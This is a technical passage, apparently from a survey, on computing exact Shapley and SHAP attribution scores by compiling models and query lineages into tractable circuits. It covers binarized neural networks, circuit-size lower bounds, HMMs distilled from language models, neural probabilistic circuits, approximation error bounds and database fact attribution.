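The last two rows assume that all 8,192 possible inputs are equally likely. Once compiled, the circuit was about 110 times faster. At these rates, the time saved makes up for the compilation time after about 17 explanations.

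However, the comparison exaggerates the circuit's advantage. The network has only 8,192 possible inputs, so a table of its outputs has fewer rows than the circuit has nodes. The black-box method computed such a table in advance but then applied the Shapley formula directly. A program that combined the table's entries one feature at a time would need only 53,248 additions to find the totals for every coalition, which takes a fraction of a second. The experiment therefore shows that the compiled circuit gives the correct scores, but the network is too small to show that compilation is necessary.

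### Networks for handwritten digits

In an earlier experiment with far more inputs, Shi, Shih and colleagues (*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, 2020) compiled networks that distinguish two handwritten digits in black-and-white images of 16 × 16 pixels. There are 2²⁵⁶ such images, too many to list. The networks slide a 3 × 3 filter across the image to produce a 7 × 7 grid, then a 2 × 2 filter to produce a 3 × 3 grid, which feeds a single output neuron. Shi and colleagues trained the networks with sigmoid activations, then replaced the sigmoids with step functions before compiling.

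They compiled to sentential decision diagrams (SDDs), a kind of d-DNNF that follows a vtree. An SDD's or-gates branch on several mutually exclusive conditions, whereas an ordered decision diagram branches on the two values of a variable.

| Task | Test accuracy | Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 98.74% | 5,900 | 28,735 |
| 1 or 2, first network | 98.18% | 1,298 | 3,653 |
| 1 or 2, second network | 96.93% | 203 | 440 |

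The last two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their random starting weights, yet one circuit has six times as many nodes as the other. The size of a compiled circuit therefore depends on what the network has learned as well as its architecture.

The design probably helps too. Each cell of the 3 × 3 grid depends on a 5 × 5 pixel patch, and neighbouring patches overlap by only one row or column, so a compiler can treat the patches almost separately.

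Shi and colleagues used the circuits for exact queries, though not for SHAP scores. For one image of a 0, they found that three white pixels guarantee the decision whatever the other 253 pixels are. They also measured how many pixels one has to change to reverse a decision. For the two networks that tell 1 from 2, the average over all possible images was 11.77 for the first and 3.62 for the second, but on real test images it was only 4.47 and 2.61. Most possible images look like random noise, so an exact average over all of them may describe real digits poorly, as may SHAP scores that treat pixels as independent fair coins.

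### How precise weights enlarge a single neuron

Shi and colleagues also compiled single neurons with 256 inputs. A neuron's decision diagram has to encode the running total of the weights. After k inputs there can be 2ᵏ different totals, but near the end many of them lead to the same decisions, because few inputs remain to separate them. The diagram is therefore widest in the middle, and its size is at most of order 2^(n/2) for n inputs, or about 10³⁸ for 256 inputs.

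As with logistic regression, whole-number weights leave far fewer possible totals. If the absolute values of the weights and threshold add up to W, the circuit size is at most of order nW. When we round real weights, each extra digit we keep multiplies W by about ten. In the experiment on 0 and 1, neurons reached about 97.8% accuracy with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. With five digits, all ten attempts ran out of memory.

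### Where the difficulty goes

Long compile times and large circuits are partly unavoidable. SHAP scores take polynomial time to compute on a d-DNNF, but computing them directly is #P-hard for some classes of models. Unless #P-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time, each of these classes must contain models that have no small circuit or whose small circuits take a long time to find. In practice, a compiler can also fail for the less fundamental reason that it uses an unsuitable variable order or kind of circuit.

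### The wrong order or structure

Consider the function

(x₁ ∨ y₁) ∧ (x₂ ∨ y₂) ∧ … ∧ (xₙ ∨ yₙ)

with twenty pairs. An ordered decision diagram that reads x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on can deal with each pair and forget it, so it needs only 40 nodes. If it reads all the x variables first, it has to remember exactly which of them were 0, because each of those requires its partner to be 1. That takes 2²⁰ nodes, or about a million, at the halfway point alone.

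*Connecting Width and Structure in Knowledge Compilation* (2017) shows that more flexible circuits have the same problem if their vtree separates the x variables from the y variables. The proof uses a method from communication complexity, which studies how much information two people must exchange to compute a function when each sees only part of the input. The method works with sets of inputs called rectangles. An input belongs to a rectangle exactly when its x part passes one test and its y part passes another. If a circuit of size s follows such a vtree, at most s rectangles are enough to cover the inputs it accepts, so proving that a function needs many rectangles also proves that it needs a large circuit.

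There are 2ⁿ accepted inputs in which every yᵢ is the opposite of xᵢ, and no rectangle of accepted inputs can contain two of them. For example, with two pairs, a rectangle that contained both x = (0, 1) with y = (1, 0) and x = (1, 1) with y = (0, 0) would also contain x = (0, 1) with y = (0, 0), because a rectangle tests x and y separately. But the function is false on that input, since x₁ and y₁ are both 0. The cover therefore needs at least 2ⁿ rectangles, and the circuit has at least that size.

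The choice of circuit type can similarly affect circuit size. Darwiche reports that some functions have small SDDs but only exponentially large ordered decision diagrams. General d-DNNF circuits can be exponentially smaller than both SDDs and the decision-DNNF circuits that most top-down compilers produce. A small d-DNNF may therefore exist even when a compiler runs out of memory. But a stricter structure is sometimes necessary, for example when the model's circuit has to be compatible with a circuit for dependent features.

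### Functions with no small circuit

For some functions, no choice of order or structure keeps the circuit small. *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas* (2014) constructs such functions from graphs, with a variable for each node and a clause u ∨ v for each edge. The graphs are expanders, which have few edges per node but are so well connected that any division into two large groups cuts many edges. The formulas grow linearly with the number of nodes, but the paper proves that every decomposable circuit for them that negates only single variables, deterministic or not, grows exponentially. The proof does not rely on P ≠ NP or any other unproven assumption.

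The proof of this result also uses rectangles. According to *Parameterized Compilation Lower Bounds for Restricted CNF-formulas* (2016), any such circuit of size s gives a cover by s rectangles, each of which may divide the variables differently. A rectangle's division may separate the two ends of an edge u–v. If such a rectangle contained one input with u = 0 and another with v = 0, it would also contain an input that combines their halves so that both are 0, which violates the clause u ∨ v. So one end of the edge must be 1 throughout the rectangle.

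In an expander, a roughly even division cuts many edges that share no nodes, so each rectangle forces many variables to be 1. Because each node has only a few neighbours, only an exponentially small share of the accepted inputs satisfies all these restrictions, and covering every accepted input takes exponentially many rectangles. *A characterization of efficiently compilable constraint languages* (2023) also proves exponential bounds for formulas built from other types of constraint.

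The result carries over to neural networks because Bassan and colleagues show how to translate any Boolean circuit into an equivalent network in polynomial time. For the expander formulas, one hidden layer is enough. If true is coded as 1 and false as −1, a hidden neuron that tests u + v + 1 ≥ 0 represents the clause u ∨ v, and the output neuron checks that every hidden neuron is active. This network has only as many hidden neurons as the graph has edges, but its smallest d-DNNF is exponentially large. The theorem applies to networks constructed for the proof and doesn't establish how often training produces similar ones.

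### Small circuits that are hard to find

If a formula is never true, its smallest circuit is the constant "false". But a compiler can only return that constant after proving that the formula has no solution, which is NP-hard in general. So the finished circuit may be tiny even though the compiler had to work through enormous intermediate results.

Bertossi and León illustrate this kind of collapse with a network of four neurons. One hidden neuron, h₂, is active when at least two of the three inputs are 0, and another, h₃, when at least two are 1. The output neuron is active when at least two of h₁, h₂ and ¬h₃ are true. Since ¬h₃ is equivalent to h₂, this happens exactly when h₂ is active, regardless of h₁, so the network computes h₂. Substituting the hidden neurons' formulas into the output neuron's gives a formula several lines long, which a solver simplifies to three short clauses. In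 the housing experiment, producing and simplifying such formulas took 1.3 hours, while building the final circuit took less than a second.

Finding a circuit can be hard even for one neuron. Suppose a neuron is active when

2(k₁x₁ + … + kₙxₙ) + z ≥ 2c + 1,

where the k's and c are whole numbers. The input z matters only if some of the k's add up to exactly c. With the numbers 1, 2 and 5 and c = 4, no subset works, so the neuron ignores z. Deciding this in general is NP-hard by number partitioning. An ordered decision diagram would quickly reveal whether z matters, so no polynomial-time algorithm can compile neurons with arbitrary weights into such diagrams unless P = NP.

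Compiling a CNF into an SDD takes time exponential only in the formula's treewidth, which is low when the variables interact in a nearly tree-like way. This bound was not useful for the housing network, whose formula had a treewidth of 12, the maximum for 13 variables. Other measures of simplicity, such as modular pathwidth, are less helpful. *Parameterized Compilation Lower Bounds for Restricted CNF-formulas* gives formulas of size n and modular pathwidth k that need circuits of size n^Ω(k), so the exponent of n has to grow with k.

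### Width, depth and sparsity of binarized networks

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* examines how the depth, width and sparsity of a binarized network affect how hard its interventional scores are to compute. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the largest number of neurons in a layer. The paper measures sparsity by a threshold R. Each neuron is active if at least R of its inputs have the value that its weights favour, so R is 2 for our neuron. A network with a low R counts as sparse even if no connections are missing.

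| What is limited | Cost of exact scores |
|---|---|
| Depth | Still #P-hard with one hidden layer |
| Width | Polynomial, but the power can grow with the width |
| Width and R | Polynomial, with a fixed power |

The proof for depth turns each clause of a CNF formula with three variables per clause into one hidden neuron, much as in the expander network above. Counting the formula's solutions then reduces to computing scores. Limiting a network to one hidden layer therefore doesn't help if that layer can be as wide as necessary.

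The results for width rest on counting. We can evaluate one neuron by reading the inputs in order and counting the favourable ones, stopping the count at R, which needs R + 1 states. For a hidden layer of W neurons, we run W counters side by side, which gives at most (R + 1)ᵂ combinations of states. After the last input, the counters determine which neurons in the first hidden layer are active. A table with at most 2ᵂ rows then gives the network's output for each pattern of activity, so further layers only add to the time needed to fill in the table.

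The result is a tensor train, so the method described earlier computes its exact interventional scores. The result is also an ordered decision diagram whose nodes record the position and the counters.

| Width of first layer | R | Combinations of counters, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 27 |
| 3 | 50 | 132,651 |
| 10 | 2 | 59,049 |
| 10 | 50 | about 10¹⁷ |

If R can be as large as the number of inputs, n, the number of combinations grows roughly as nᵂ. This is polynomial in n for any fixed width W, but a width of 10 already gives roughly n¹⁰. If R is also fixed, the number of combinations no longer depends on n, and the total time is a constant, which may be huge, times a fixed power of the network's other dimensions.

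These are upper limits, and real circuits can be much smaller. If every neuron in the housing network needed seven favourable inputs, the formula would allow 8¹³ combinations, or about 550 billion, although the network has only 8,192 possible inputs. The digit networks have 49 neurons in their first layer, yet one of the compiled circuits has only 203 nodes.

### Continuous weights and larger networks

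Weights with decimal places do not by themselves prevent compilation. Shi and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active when

1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52.

Checking the eight possible inputs shows that this is equivalent to A + B − C ≥ 1, so the neuron is active when at least two of A, B and ¬C are true. This is our earlier small neuron with one input negated. Decimal weights cause trouble when they produce many different totals that lead to different decisions.

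Sigmoid activations are a more serious problem. Exact scores for the output of a single sigmoid neuron are #P-hard to compute, as they are for logistic regression. A single neuron is a network with a depth and width of one, so the results for narrow binarized networks cannot extend to sigmoid networks in general. Replacing the sigmoids with step functions after training, as Shi and colleagues did, makes compilation possible but produces a different model.

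For large networks, width is the main concern. With a thousand neurons in the first hidden layer and R = 2, the counting method allows up to 3¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a 478-digit number. The theorem therefore offers no practical guarantee of finding a small circuit for a network of that size, although a particular network may still have one. Bertossi and León leave open how far their method can be adapted to non-binary networks.

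## When the circuit only approximates the model

If a trained model is too large to compile, we can train a circuit to imitate it and explain the circuit instead. Attribution scores that are exact for the circuit can still be wrong for the original model. The size of the error depends on how often the two models disagree and on which inputs.

### Distilling a language model into a hidden Markov model

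A language model such as GPT-2 writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives the probability of the next token, but the probability that "winter" will appear somewhere in the next thirty tokens is a sum over an enormous number of continuations. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) estimates such probabilities with a hidden Markov model (HMM) distilled from GPT2-large. The HMM has 4,096 hidden states and, according to *Norm-Q* (2025), 223 million parameters, compared with 774 million for GPT2-large.

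They sample 32-token texts from GPT2-large and fit the HMM by maximising its average log-probability on them. This minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

KL = E[ log p(text) − log q(text) ],

where p is the language model, q is the HMM and the average runs over texts that the language model writes. The first term doesn't depend on the HMM, so only the second matters for training. Training took 40 rounds, each with 200,000 new samples.

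The HMM can then compute the exact probability, under its own distribution, that a text will satisfy a requirement such as containing certain keywords. To generate text, the method multiplies GPT-2's probability for each possible next token by the HMM's probability that the requirement will be met if that token comes next. All the generated sentences contained the required keywords, but this doesn't prove that the HMM imitates GPT-2 well, because any token that makes the requirement impossible gets probability zero however inaccurate the HMM's other probabilities are.

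Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, extend the method to any requirement that a finite automaton can check. The running time is of order nmh² for a text of n tokens, an automaton with m edges and an HMM with h hidden states. They distil TULU2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, into an HMM with 32,768 states and about 2 billion parameters, using 5 million samples. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) adds automata with a stack, which can check nested structures such as matching brackets. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) uses a distilled HMM to compute the expected probability that the finished text will have a property such as toxicity. This is the same kind of expected prediction used for missing features, with the tokens written so far as the known features.

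These papers all use the HMM to control generation, and none computes attributions. Suppose we want to know how much each earlier token contributed to the probability of the next one. Under the conditional rule and the HMM's own distribution, a coalition's value is the probability of the next token given the tokens in the coalition, which is easy to compute. The full score can be hard to compute because HMMs include naive Bayes models, but we can estimate it by sampling orders of the tokens.

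Under the interventional rule, even one coalition's value can be hard to compute. The HMM's next-token probability is a ratio of two probabilities, and if the hidden state never changes, it has the same logistic form as a naive Bayes classifier's output. The polynomial-time algorithms for data from a hidden Markov model apply to the probability of a whole text, which an HMM computes as a weighted automaton, rather than to the next-token probability.

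### What the substitute misses

*Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li et al., 2025) gives an example in which an HMM distilled from GPT2-large is a poor imitation. In the sentence "They fired the coach after just one …", the word "coach" should make "season" or "game" more likely to come next, but replacing it with "employee" barely changes the HMM's prediction. With the "employee" sentence as the reference input, the baseline score of "coach" would therefore be close to zero. That score would be exact for the HMM, but it would miss the effect that "coach" has on a better language model's prediction.

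One reason is that the HMM's only record of earlier tokens is its current hidden state. Yidou-Weng and colleagues prove that the mutual information between the earlier and later tokens, or how much one reveals about the other, is at most the logarithm of the number of hidden states. This limit is 12 bits for 4,096 states, and using eight times as many states raises it to only 15 bits.

Their solution is to let the language model read the earlier tokens and predict the hidden state, while the HMM handles only the continuation. This lowers perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by roughly 10–15% overall and by 60% for the next token. But it brings back the original difficulty for attribution, because a neural network now processes the earlier tokens and the HMM can no longer sum them out.

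How well a substitute imitates the model also depends on the text used to train it. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) reports a large shift between ordinary text and mathematical reasoning. The paper trains its HMM on continuations of 2,000 mathematics prompts and deliberately overfits it to them, which improved control on those problems. There is no reason to expect the same HMM to imitate the language model well on other subjects.

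### Neural probabilistic circuits

Another approach is to build a new model that is partly a circuit. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, classify images in two stages. A neural network estimates the probabilities of a few attributes, such as the colour, shape, symbol and text of a traffic sign. A smooth, decomposable probabilistic circuit represents the joint distribution of the attributes and the class. The model's output is

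P(class | image) = Σ P(class | attributes) × Π P(attribute | image),

where the sum runs over all combinations of attribute values and the product over the attributes. The formula assumes that the attributes contain all the information in the image that is relevant to the class, and that they are independent of each other once the image is known.

Chen and colleagues either learn the circuit from data or write it by hand as a weighted list of rules. The table gives their test accuracies as percentages, averaged over five runs. A concept bottleneck model also predicts human-readable concepts first, but then applies a linear layer.

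| Task | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck | Learned circuit | Hand-written circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two handwritten digits | 99.06 | 98.61 | 99.17 | 99.19 |
| German traffic signs | 99.94 | 99.81 | 99.89 | 99.94 |
| Celebrity faces, 127 classes | 36.96 | 16.55 | 33.74 | 31.73 |
| Animals, 50 classes | 93.35 | 82.29 | 87.28 | 68.52 |

On the first two tasks, the circuits were not noticeably less accurate than the ordinary network. On animals, the learned circuit was about 6 percentage points less accurate, and the hand-written one was about 25 points less accurate.

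We can explain these models' predictions exactly in terms of attributes, but not pixels. With four attributes there are only 16 coalitions, so we can compute Shapley values directly from the definition. Chen and colleagues instead summed out one attribute at a time and measured the loss of accuracy. For traffic signs, accuracy fell a lot without the symbol or the text but changed little without the colour or the shape. This test can underrate attributes that duplicate each other. For example, a stop sign's colour can be informative even if the text is enough to recognise the sign.

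An exact score for "red" also cannot show whether the network detected red in the sign or in the background. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attribute network is still a black box and may rely on such spurious cues. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) proves that small changes to an image can alter the class probabilities only as much as they alter the attribute probabilities. The circuit therefore adds no weakness of its own, but if an attacker causes the network to predict the wrong attributes, the exact explanation will be based on those attributes.

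The circuit can also become slow. Chen and Zhao show that the computation needed for a prediction grows with the number of attribute combinations, so ten attributes with five values each would require almost ten million terms. Finding the combination that contributes most to a prediction is also difficult, because the circuits need not be deterministic. Chen and colleagues try every combination, which is practical only because their tasks have few attributes.

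They also bound the model's error by the sum of the attribute errors plus twice the circuit's error. With attribute errors of 0.01 and 0.02 and a circuit error of 0.005, the model's error is at most 0.04. These errors are distances from the true probabilities, and the attribute errors are averages over images. The bound therefore describes typical accuracy and does not guarantee anything about the explanation of a particular image.

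### When the predictor is close on every input

A stronger kind of closeness does give a guarantee. If a model f and its substitute g differ by at most e on every input, their SHAP scores under the same distribution differ by at most 2e. The proof takes three steps:

1. For any coalition, the two values are averages of f and g over the same inputs with the same weights, so they differ by at most e.
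2. A feature's gain is the difference between two such values, so the gains for f and g differ by at most 2e.
3. A score is a weighted average of gains, with weights that add up to 1, so the scores also differ by at most 2e.

The argument works for conditional, interventional and baseline scores. The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose f is always 0, and g is 0.1 when its only feature is 1 and −0.1 otherwise. If the feature is 1 in 1% of cases, its score for the input 1 is 0 under f but 0.198 under g, a difference of nearly twice the 0.1 gap between f and g.

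The same bound applies to rankings. The difference between the scores of features i and j is a weighted average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) over the coalitions S that contain neither. Replacing f with g changes this difference by at most 2e, so two features whose scores under g are more than 2e apart are in the same order under f.

In a logistic regression with thirty yes/no features, rounding each weight to three decimal places changes the log-odds by at most 30 × 0.0005 = 0.015. The slope of the logistic function is never more than ¼, so the predicted probability changes by at most 0.00375. The exact scores of the rounded model are therefore within twice that, 0.0075, of the original's. When the features are independent, we can compute the rounded model's scores by tabulating the possible totals of its weights.

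Proving that e is small is much harder for neural networks. A network can encode any logical formula by outputting 1 for solutions and 0 otherwise. This network is within ½ of the constant 0 on every input only if the formula has no solution, so checking even this crude bound is as hard as deciding whether a formula has a solution.

### When the predictor is close only on average

Distilling a model f into a circuit g makes g close to f on average, but a coalition's value can still be far off. If f and g differ by δ on average under the data distribution, the coalition's value under the conditional rule can be wrong by as much as δ / P(x_S), where P(x_S) is the probability of the known values. For example, if δ is 0.001 and the known values occur in one case out of 500, the error can reach 0.5.

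For example, suppose X₁ is 1 in one case out of a thousand, f always returns 0, and g returns X₁. The average difference between f and g is only 0.001, but when X₁ = 1, the score of X₁ is 0 for f and 0.999 for g.

Interventional scores can be wrong even if the average difference between the circuit and the model is zero, because they use combinations of feature values that never occur in the data. For example, the earlier models x₁ and x₁ + 10x₁(1 − x₂) give the same output on every real input but have very different interventional scores. Their conditional scores are the same, because conditioning on a real input never produces an impossible one.

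The danger is similar when an HMM is distilled from a language model. The interventional rule inserts words from one text into another and often produces sentences that the language model would almost never generate. The HMM's training data contains few such sentences, and the KL divergence gives them almost no weight.

If we can still run the original model f, we can correct the scores from the substitute circuit g. By linearity, the score for f is the score for g plus the score for f − g. We compute the score for g exactly on the circuit and estimate the score for f − g by sampling feature orders and evaluating both models on the resulting inputs. The corrected scores are estimates of the original model's scores, and they are right on average even if the substitute is poor. If the standard deviation of the sampled gains is a tenth as large for f − g as for f, the same precision takes about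 a hundredth as many samples.

### When the data distribution is wrong

So far, both models have used the same data distribution. In practice, the predictor may be exact while the distribution is approximate. In the keyword method, for example, the automaton checks the requirement exactly, and only the HMM's distribution over texts is approximate.

A common measure of this error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If this distance is t and all predictions lie between 0 and 1, the interventional value of any coalition changes by at most t, and each score by at most 2t. Under the conditional rule, the error in a coalition's value can be as large as t / P(x_S).

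Suppose 1% of patients have a rare symptom, and 90% of those patients have flu. A learned distribution has the correct 1% but gives those patients only a 10% chance of flu. The error affects 0.8% of all patients, so t is 0.008. But if the predictor returns whether the patient has flu, the value of knowing the symptom is 0.1 under the learned distribution instead of 0.9.

Leland and Choi (2025) prove in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits* that a small total variation distance guarantees small absolute errors in marginals and in the probability of the most probable state, but not in conditional probabilities.

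The next table lists the bounds on the error of a score. Here p(x) is the probability of x, the complete input being explained, and is never greater than the probability of any subset of its values. With many features, p(x) is usually tiny, so the bounds that divide by it are rarely useful.

| What is approximate | Interventional score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor, within e on every input | 2e | 2e |
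| Predictor, within δ on average | No general bound | 2δ / p(x) |
| Distribution, within total variation distance t | 2t | 2t / p(x) |

Errors from an approximate predictor and an approximate distribution can add up. If the predictor is off by at most e everywhere and the distribution by at most t, interventional scores can be off by up to 2e + 2t.

### Whether tolerating errors keeps circuits small

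Some functions have no small exact circuit, and allowing a small error does not solve this problem in general. Leland and Choi prove that, for any total variation distance below ¼, it is NP-hard to find an approximation that supports efficient marginal queries. This applies to smooth, decomposable circuits and to every other kind of model with efficient marginals.

Their proof takes a formula ψ over variables X₁ to Xₙ, adds a new variable Y and forms

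(Y ∧ ψ) ∨ (¬Y ∧ X₁ ∧ … ∧ Xₙ).

Let the target distribution be uniform over this formula's solutions. If ψ has no solution, the formula's only solution has Y = 0, so the probability of Y = 1 is zero. If ψ has at least one solution, that probability is at least ½. An approximation within ¼ must therefore give Y = 1 a probability below ¼ in the first case and above ¼ in the second, so one marginal query would show whether ψ has a solution.

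The result also covers KL divergence, the quantity that distillation minimises. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so a divergence below ⅛ (with natural logarithms) ensures a distance below ¼.

This proof concerns finding a circuit, so a small one may still exist. For example, if ψ has exactly one solution, the target distribution has two possible states and a tiny circuit can represent it, but constructing that circuit requires finding the solution.

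There is also a lower bound on the size of deterministic circuits. It uses the Sauerhoff function, which takes an n × n grid of zeros and ones as input. The function is true if the number of rows whose sum is divisible by 3 is odd, or if the number of such columns is odd. One small decision diagram can check the rows and another can check the columns, so joining them with an or-gate gives a decomposable circuit of size proportional to n². The or-gate is not deterministic, because both counts can be odd for the same grid.

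Leland and Choi combine earlier theorems to show that a d-DNNF can need exponential size even if it may give the wrong answer on nearly a quarter of all inputs. The exact attribution algorithms for yes/no classifiers require a d-DNNF, so allowing errors on a small share of inputs does not always make the circuit small enough to use.

They also claim a version for probability distributions, in which a deterministic, decomposable circuit needs exponential size to come within a total variation distance of just under 1/16. The proof has a gap because it deletes edges from a circuit to remove all states below a certain probability, which is not always possible. Take four independent coins that each show heads with probability 0.6, and a threshold of 1/32. The all-tails state has probability 0.0256 and should be removed, but every edge it uses also belongs to some state with probability 0.0864,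 which has to stay. Neither the bound for d-DNNF classifiers nor the NP-hardness proof uses this step.

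## Shapley values of training records and database facts

Exact Shapley values are simpler to compute for database rows than for training records, which usually require retraining the model on every coalition. When the players are database rows and the result is the answer to a query, we only have to run the query on the rows in each coalition, and one logical formula gives the answer for every coalition.

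### Query answers as Boolean functions

Abramovich, Deutch and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Fact Attribution for Query Answering*, give an example from a film database. A query asks whether Quentin Tarantino received a best-director nomination for a film with a listed actor. Seven facts, or rows of the database, can affect the answer: two awards, two films and three actors. Brad Pitt and Zoë Bell appear in both films, Leonardo DiCaprio appears only in *Once Upon a Time in Hollywood*, and each film has a nomination for each award. If we treat these links as fixed, the answer is yes exactly when

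(Academy ∨ BAFTA) ∧ [((Pitt ∨ Bell) ∧ (Basterds ∨ Hollywood)) ∨ (DiCaprio ∧ Hollywood)],

where each name is true if its fact is in the database. This formula is the answer's lineage. Programs such as ProvSQL produce lineage automatically, as a list of all the ways to derive the answer. Here there are ten.

The or-gate in square brackets is not deterministic, because both of its inputs can be true at once. Adding ¬(Pitt ∨ Bell) to the second input, and treating the smaller or-gates the same way, gives a deterministic, decomposable circuit.

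A coalition of facts has value 1 if the lineage is true when only those facts are present. This is the baseline rule for an input of all ones and a reference of all zeros, so the gate-by-gate algorithm for SHAP scores computes the exact Shapley values. The table also gives each fact's Banzhaf value, which is the number of the 64 coalitions of the other six facts for which adding the fact changes the answer from no to yes.

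| Fact | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|
| *Once Upon a Time in Hollywood* | 13/60 | 24 |
| Academy award, BAFTA award | 11/60 each | 20 each |
| *Inglourious Basterds* | 10/60 | 18 |
| Brad Pitt, Zoë Bell | 6/60 each | 12 each |
| Leonardo DiCaprio | 3/60 | 6 |

Only the Shapley values have a meaningful sum, which is 1. Both methods rank the facts in the same order here, and Abramovich and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the two usually gave the same ranking.

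In 2022 Deutch and colleagues connected these scores to probabilistic databases, in which each fact is present independently with some probability. They showed how to compute the Shapley values in polynomial time, given a way to compute the probability of a "yes" for any choice of these probabilities. They also applied this in practice by compiling lineages into d-DNNF circuits.

### Scores and counting are equally hard

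Deutch and colleagues left open whether the reduction also works in the other direction. Kara, Olteanu and Suciu (2023) settle a closely related question in *From Shapley Value to Model Counting and Back*. They prove that computing Shapley values is equivalent to counting a formula's solutions for any class of formulas that is closed under replacing variables with ORs of new variables.

To compute a Shapley value, we need to know how many solutions there are of each size, meaning the number of variables set to true. An ordinary counting program returns only the total. Take (A ∧ B) ∨ (C ∧ D), which has two solutions of size 2, four of size 3 and one of size 4. The program returns 7. We now replace A with A₁ ∨ A₂ and do the same for the other variables. Three settings of the new pair make A true and one makes it false, so a solution of size k becomes 3ᵏ solutions. The program now returns

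2 × 3² + 4 × 3³ + 1 × 3⁴ = 207.

With ℓ copies of each variable, the 3 becomes 2^ℓ − 1, and enough different values of ℓ give a solvable system of equations for the counts. Van den Broeck and colleagues obtained similar equations for SHAP scores by changing the feature probabilities. Copying the variables has the same effect here, since A₁ ∨ A₂ is true in three quarters of cases rather than half. Kara and colleagues again substitute ORs of new variables to recover the number of solutions from Shapley values.

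Deterministic, decomposable circuits meet the condition, because we can write A₁ ∨ A₂ as A₁ ∨ (¬A₁ ∧ A₂). Setting every feature's probability to 0 in SHAP scores produces these Shapley values, because an absent feature is then always 0. Kara and colleagues, however, remark that the two appear unrelated, and that setting every probability to ½ does not produce the Shapley values.

The equivalence also gives a new proof of a known result about fixed yes/no queries that use no table twice. Computing Shapley values takes polynomial time if such a query is hierarchical and is #P-hard otherwise. A query is hierarchical if, for any two of its variables, the sets of tables that mention them are disjoint or one contains the other. For example, "Does any listed film have a cast member?" joins a table of films with a table of film–actor pairs. It is hierarchical because the film variable appears in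 both tables and the actor variable in only one. "Does any listed film have a listed actor?" also uses a table of actors. It is not hierarchical, because the two variables share the table of pairs but each also appears in a table that the other doesn't. If the pairs are fixed, its lineage is an OR of terms "film ∧ actor", one for each pair, and counting the solutions of such formulas is #P-hard. The Tarantino query contains the same pattern, so computing its Shapley values is hard for large databases in general, even though it was easy for our seven facts.

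The Shapley values of facts are easier to approximate than SHAP scores. Arenas and colleagues ruled out fast approximations with a small relative error for the SHAP scores of DNF formulas when all inputs are equally likely, but Kara and colleagues note that fast randomised approximations exist for facts. One reason is that non-zero scores cannot be extremely small. Suppose a term of the lineage needs three facts, and no smaller set of those facts gives a "yes". Each of the three changes the answer if the other two arrive before it and all remaining facts arrive after it. With 100 facts in total, this happens in one of every 485,100 orders, so each of the three has a score of at least 1/485,100. For a fixed query, this bound shrinks only polynomially as the database grows.

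### Facts that may be false

Real databases often contain facts extracted by error-prone software, each with a probability of being true. *Expected Shapley-Like Scores of Boolean Functions* (Karmakar, Monet and colleagues, 2024) defines a fact's expected score as the average of its Shapley values within random sets of true facts, counting the value as zero whenever the fact is false.

In their example, the lineage is again (A ∧ B) ∨ (C ∧ D), and the four facts are true with probabilities 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. If all four are certain, each has a Shapley value of ¼. Now consider A, which can contribute only when A and B are both true, with probability 0.2. If C and D are true as well, which has probability 0.48, A scores ¼. Otherwise A and B share the credit and A scores ½. The expected score of A is therefore

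0.2 × (0.48 × ¼ + 0.52 × ½) = 0.076.

B has the same expected score, while C and D each have 0.216. The four scores add up to 0.584, the probability that the answer is yes.

A fact is now in one of three states: false, true but not yet in the coalition, or in the coalition. The calculation therefore has to track the number of true facts as well as the coalition's size. Karmakar and colleagues prove that this adds only polynomial time. For any class of formulas that are easy to evaluate when no facts are present, computing expected Shapley values is equivalent to computing the probability that a formula is true. They also give an algorithm for deterministic, decomposable circuits and implement it in ProvSQL.

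### All the scores from one gradient

Scoring each fact separately wastes work when a lineage contains thousands of them. Abramovich and colleagues compute all the scores together from the derivatives of the probability that the answer is "yes". If every fact in the film example is present with probability ½, this probability is 0.46875. Its derivative with respect to one fact's probability is the chance that adding the fact changes the answer. Adding DiCaprio changes the answer when at least one award is present (0.75), Pitt and Bell are both absent (0.25) and *Once Upon a Time in Hollywood* is present (0.5). The product is 0.09375, or 6 of the 64 coalitions, which is his Banzhaf value.

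One pass up the circuit computes the probabilities, and one pass down computes all the derivatives, as in neural network backpropagation. Computing all the Banzhaf values takes time linear in the circuit's size. For Shapley values, each node stores a list with one entry per coalition size. With n facts, the total time is at most proportional to n² times the circuit's size.

The integral behind *QuadraSHAP* also shows the connection. If every fact is present with the same probability t, a fact's Shapley value is the average of its derivative as t runs from 0 to 1. For DiCaprio, this is the integral of t²(2 − t)(1 − t)², which equals 1/20, or 3/60. Quadrature would therefore give all the exact Shapley values from about n/2 gradient calculations, without the lists.

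Abramovich and colleagues also shrink the circuit by merging facts that play the same role. Pitt and Bell appear in the same films, so a single variable for "Pitt or Bell" can replace both during compilation. Merging can create new symmetries, and the algorithm checks for more each time it branches on a variable.

They tested their program against ExaShap, the previous best exact method, on 301 queries from three databases, with a limit of one hour per lineage. The academic and IMDB queries together have nearly a million lineages. The TPC-H benchmark has only 165 lineages, but they contain 1,918 facts on average and up to 139,095.

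| Database | Lineages solved, ExaShap | Lineages solved, new program | Queries fully solved, ExaShap | Queries fully solved, new program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 98.84% | 98.84% | 97.82% | 97.82% |
| IMDB | 99.53% | 99.89% | 65.48% | 87.31% |
| TPC-H | 85.46% | 91.52% | 50.00% | 58.33% |
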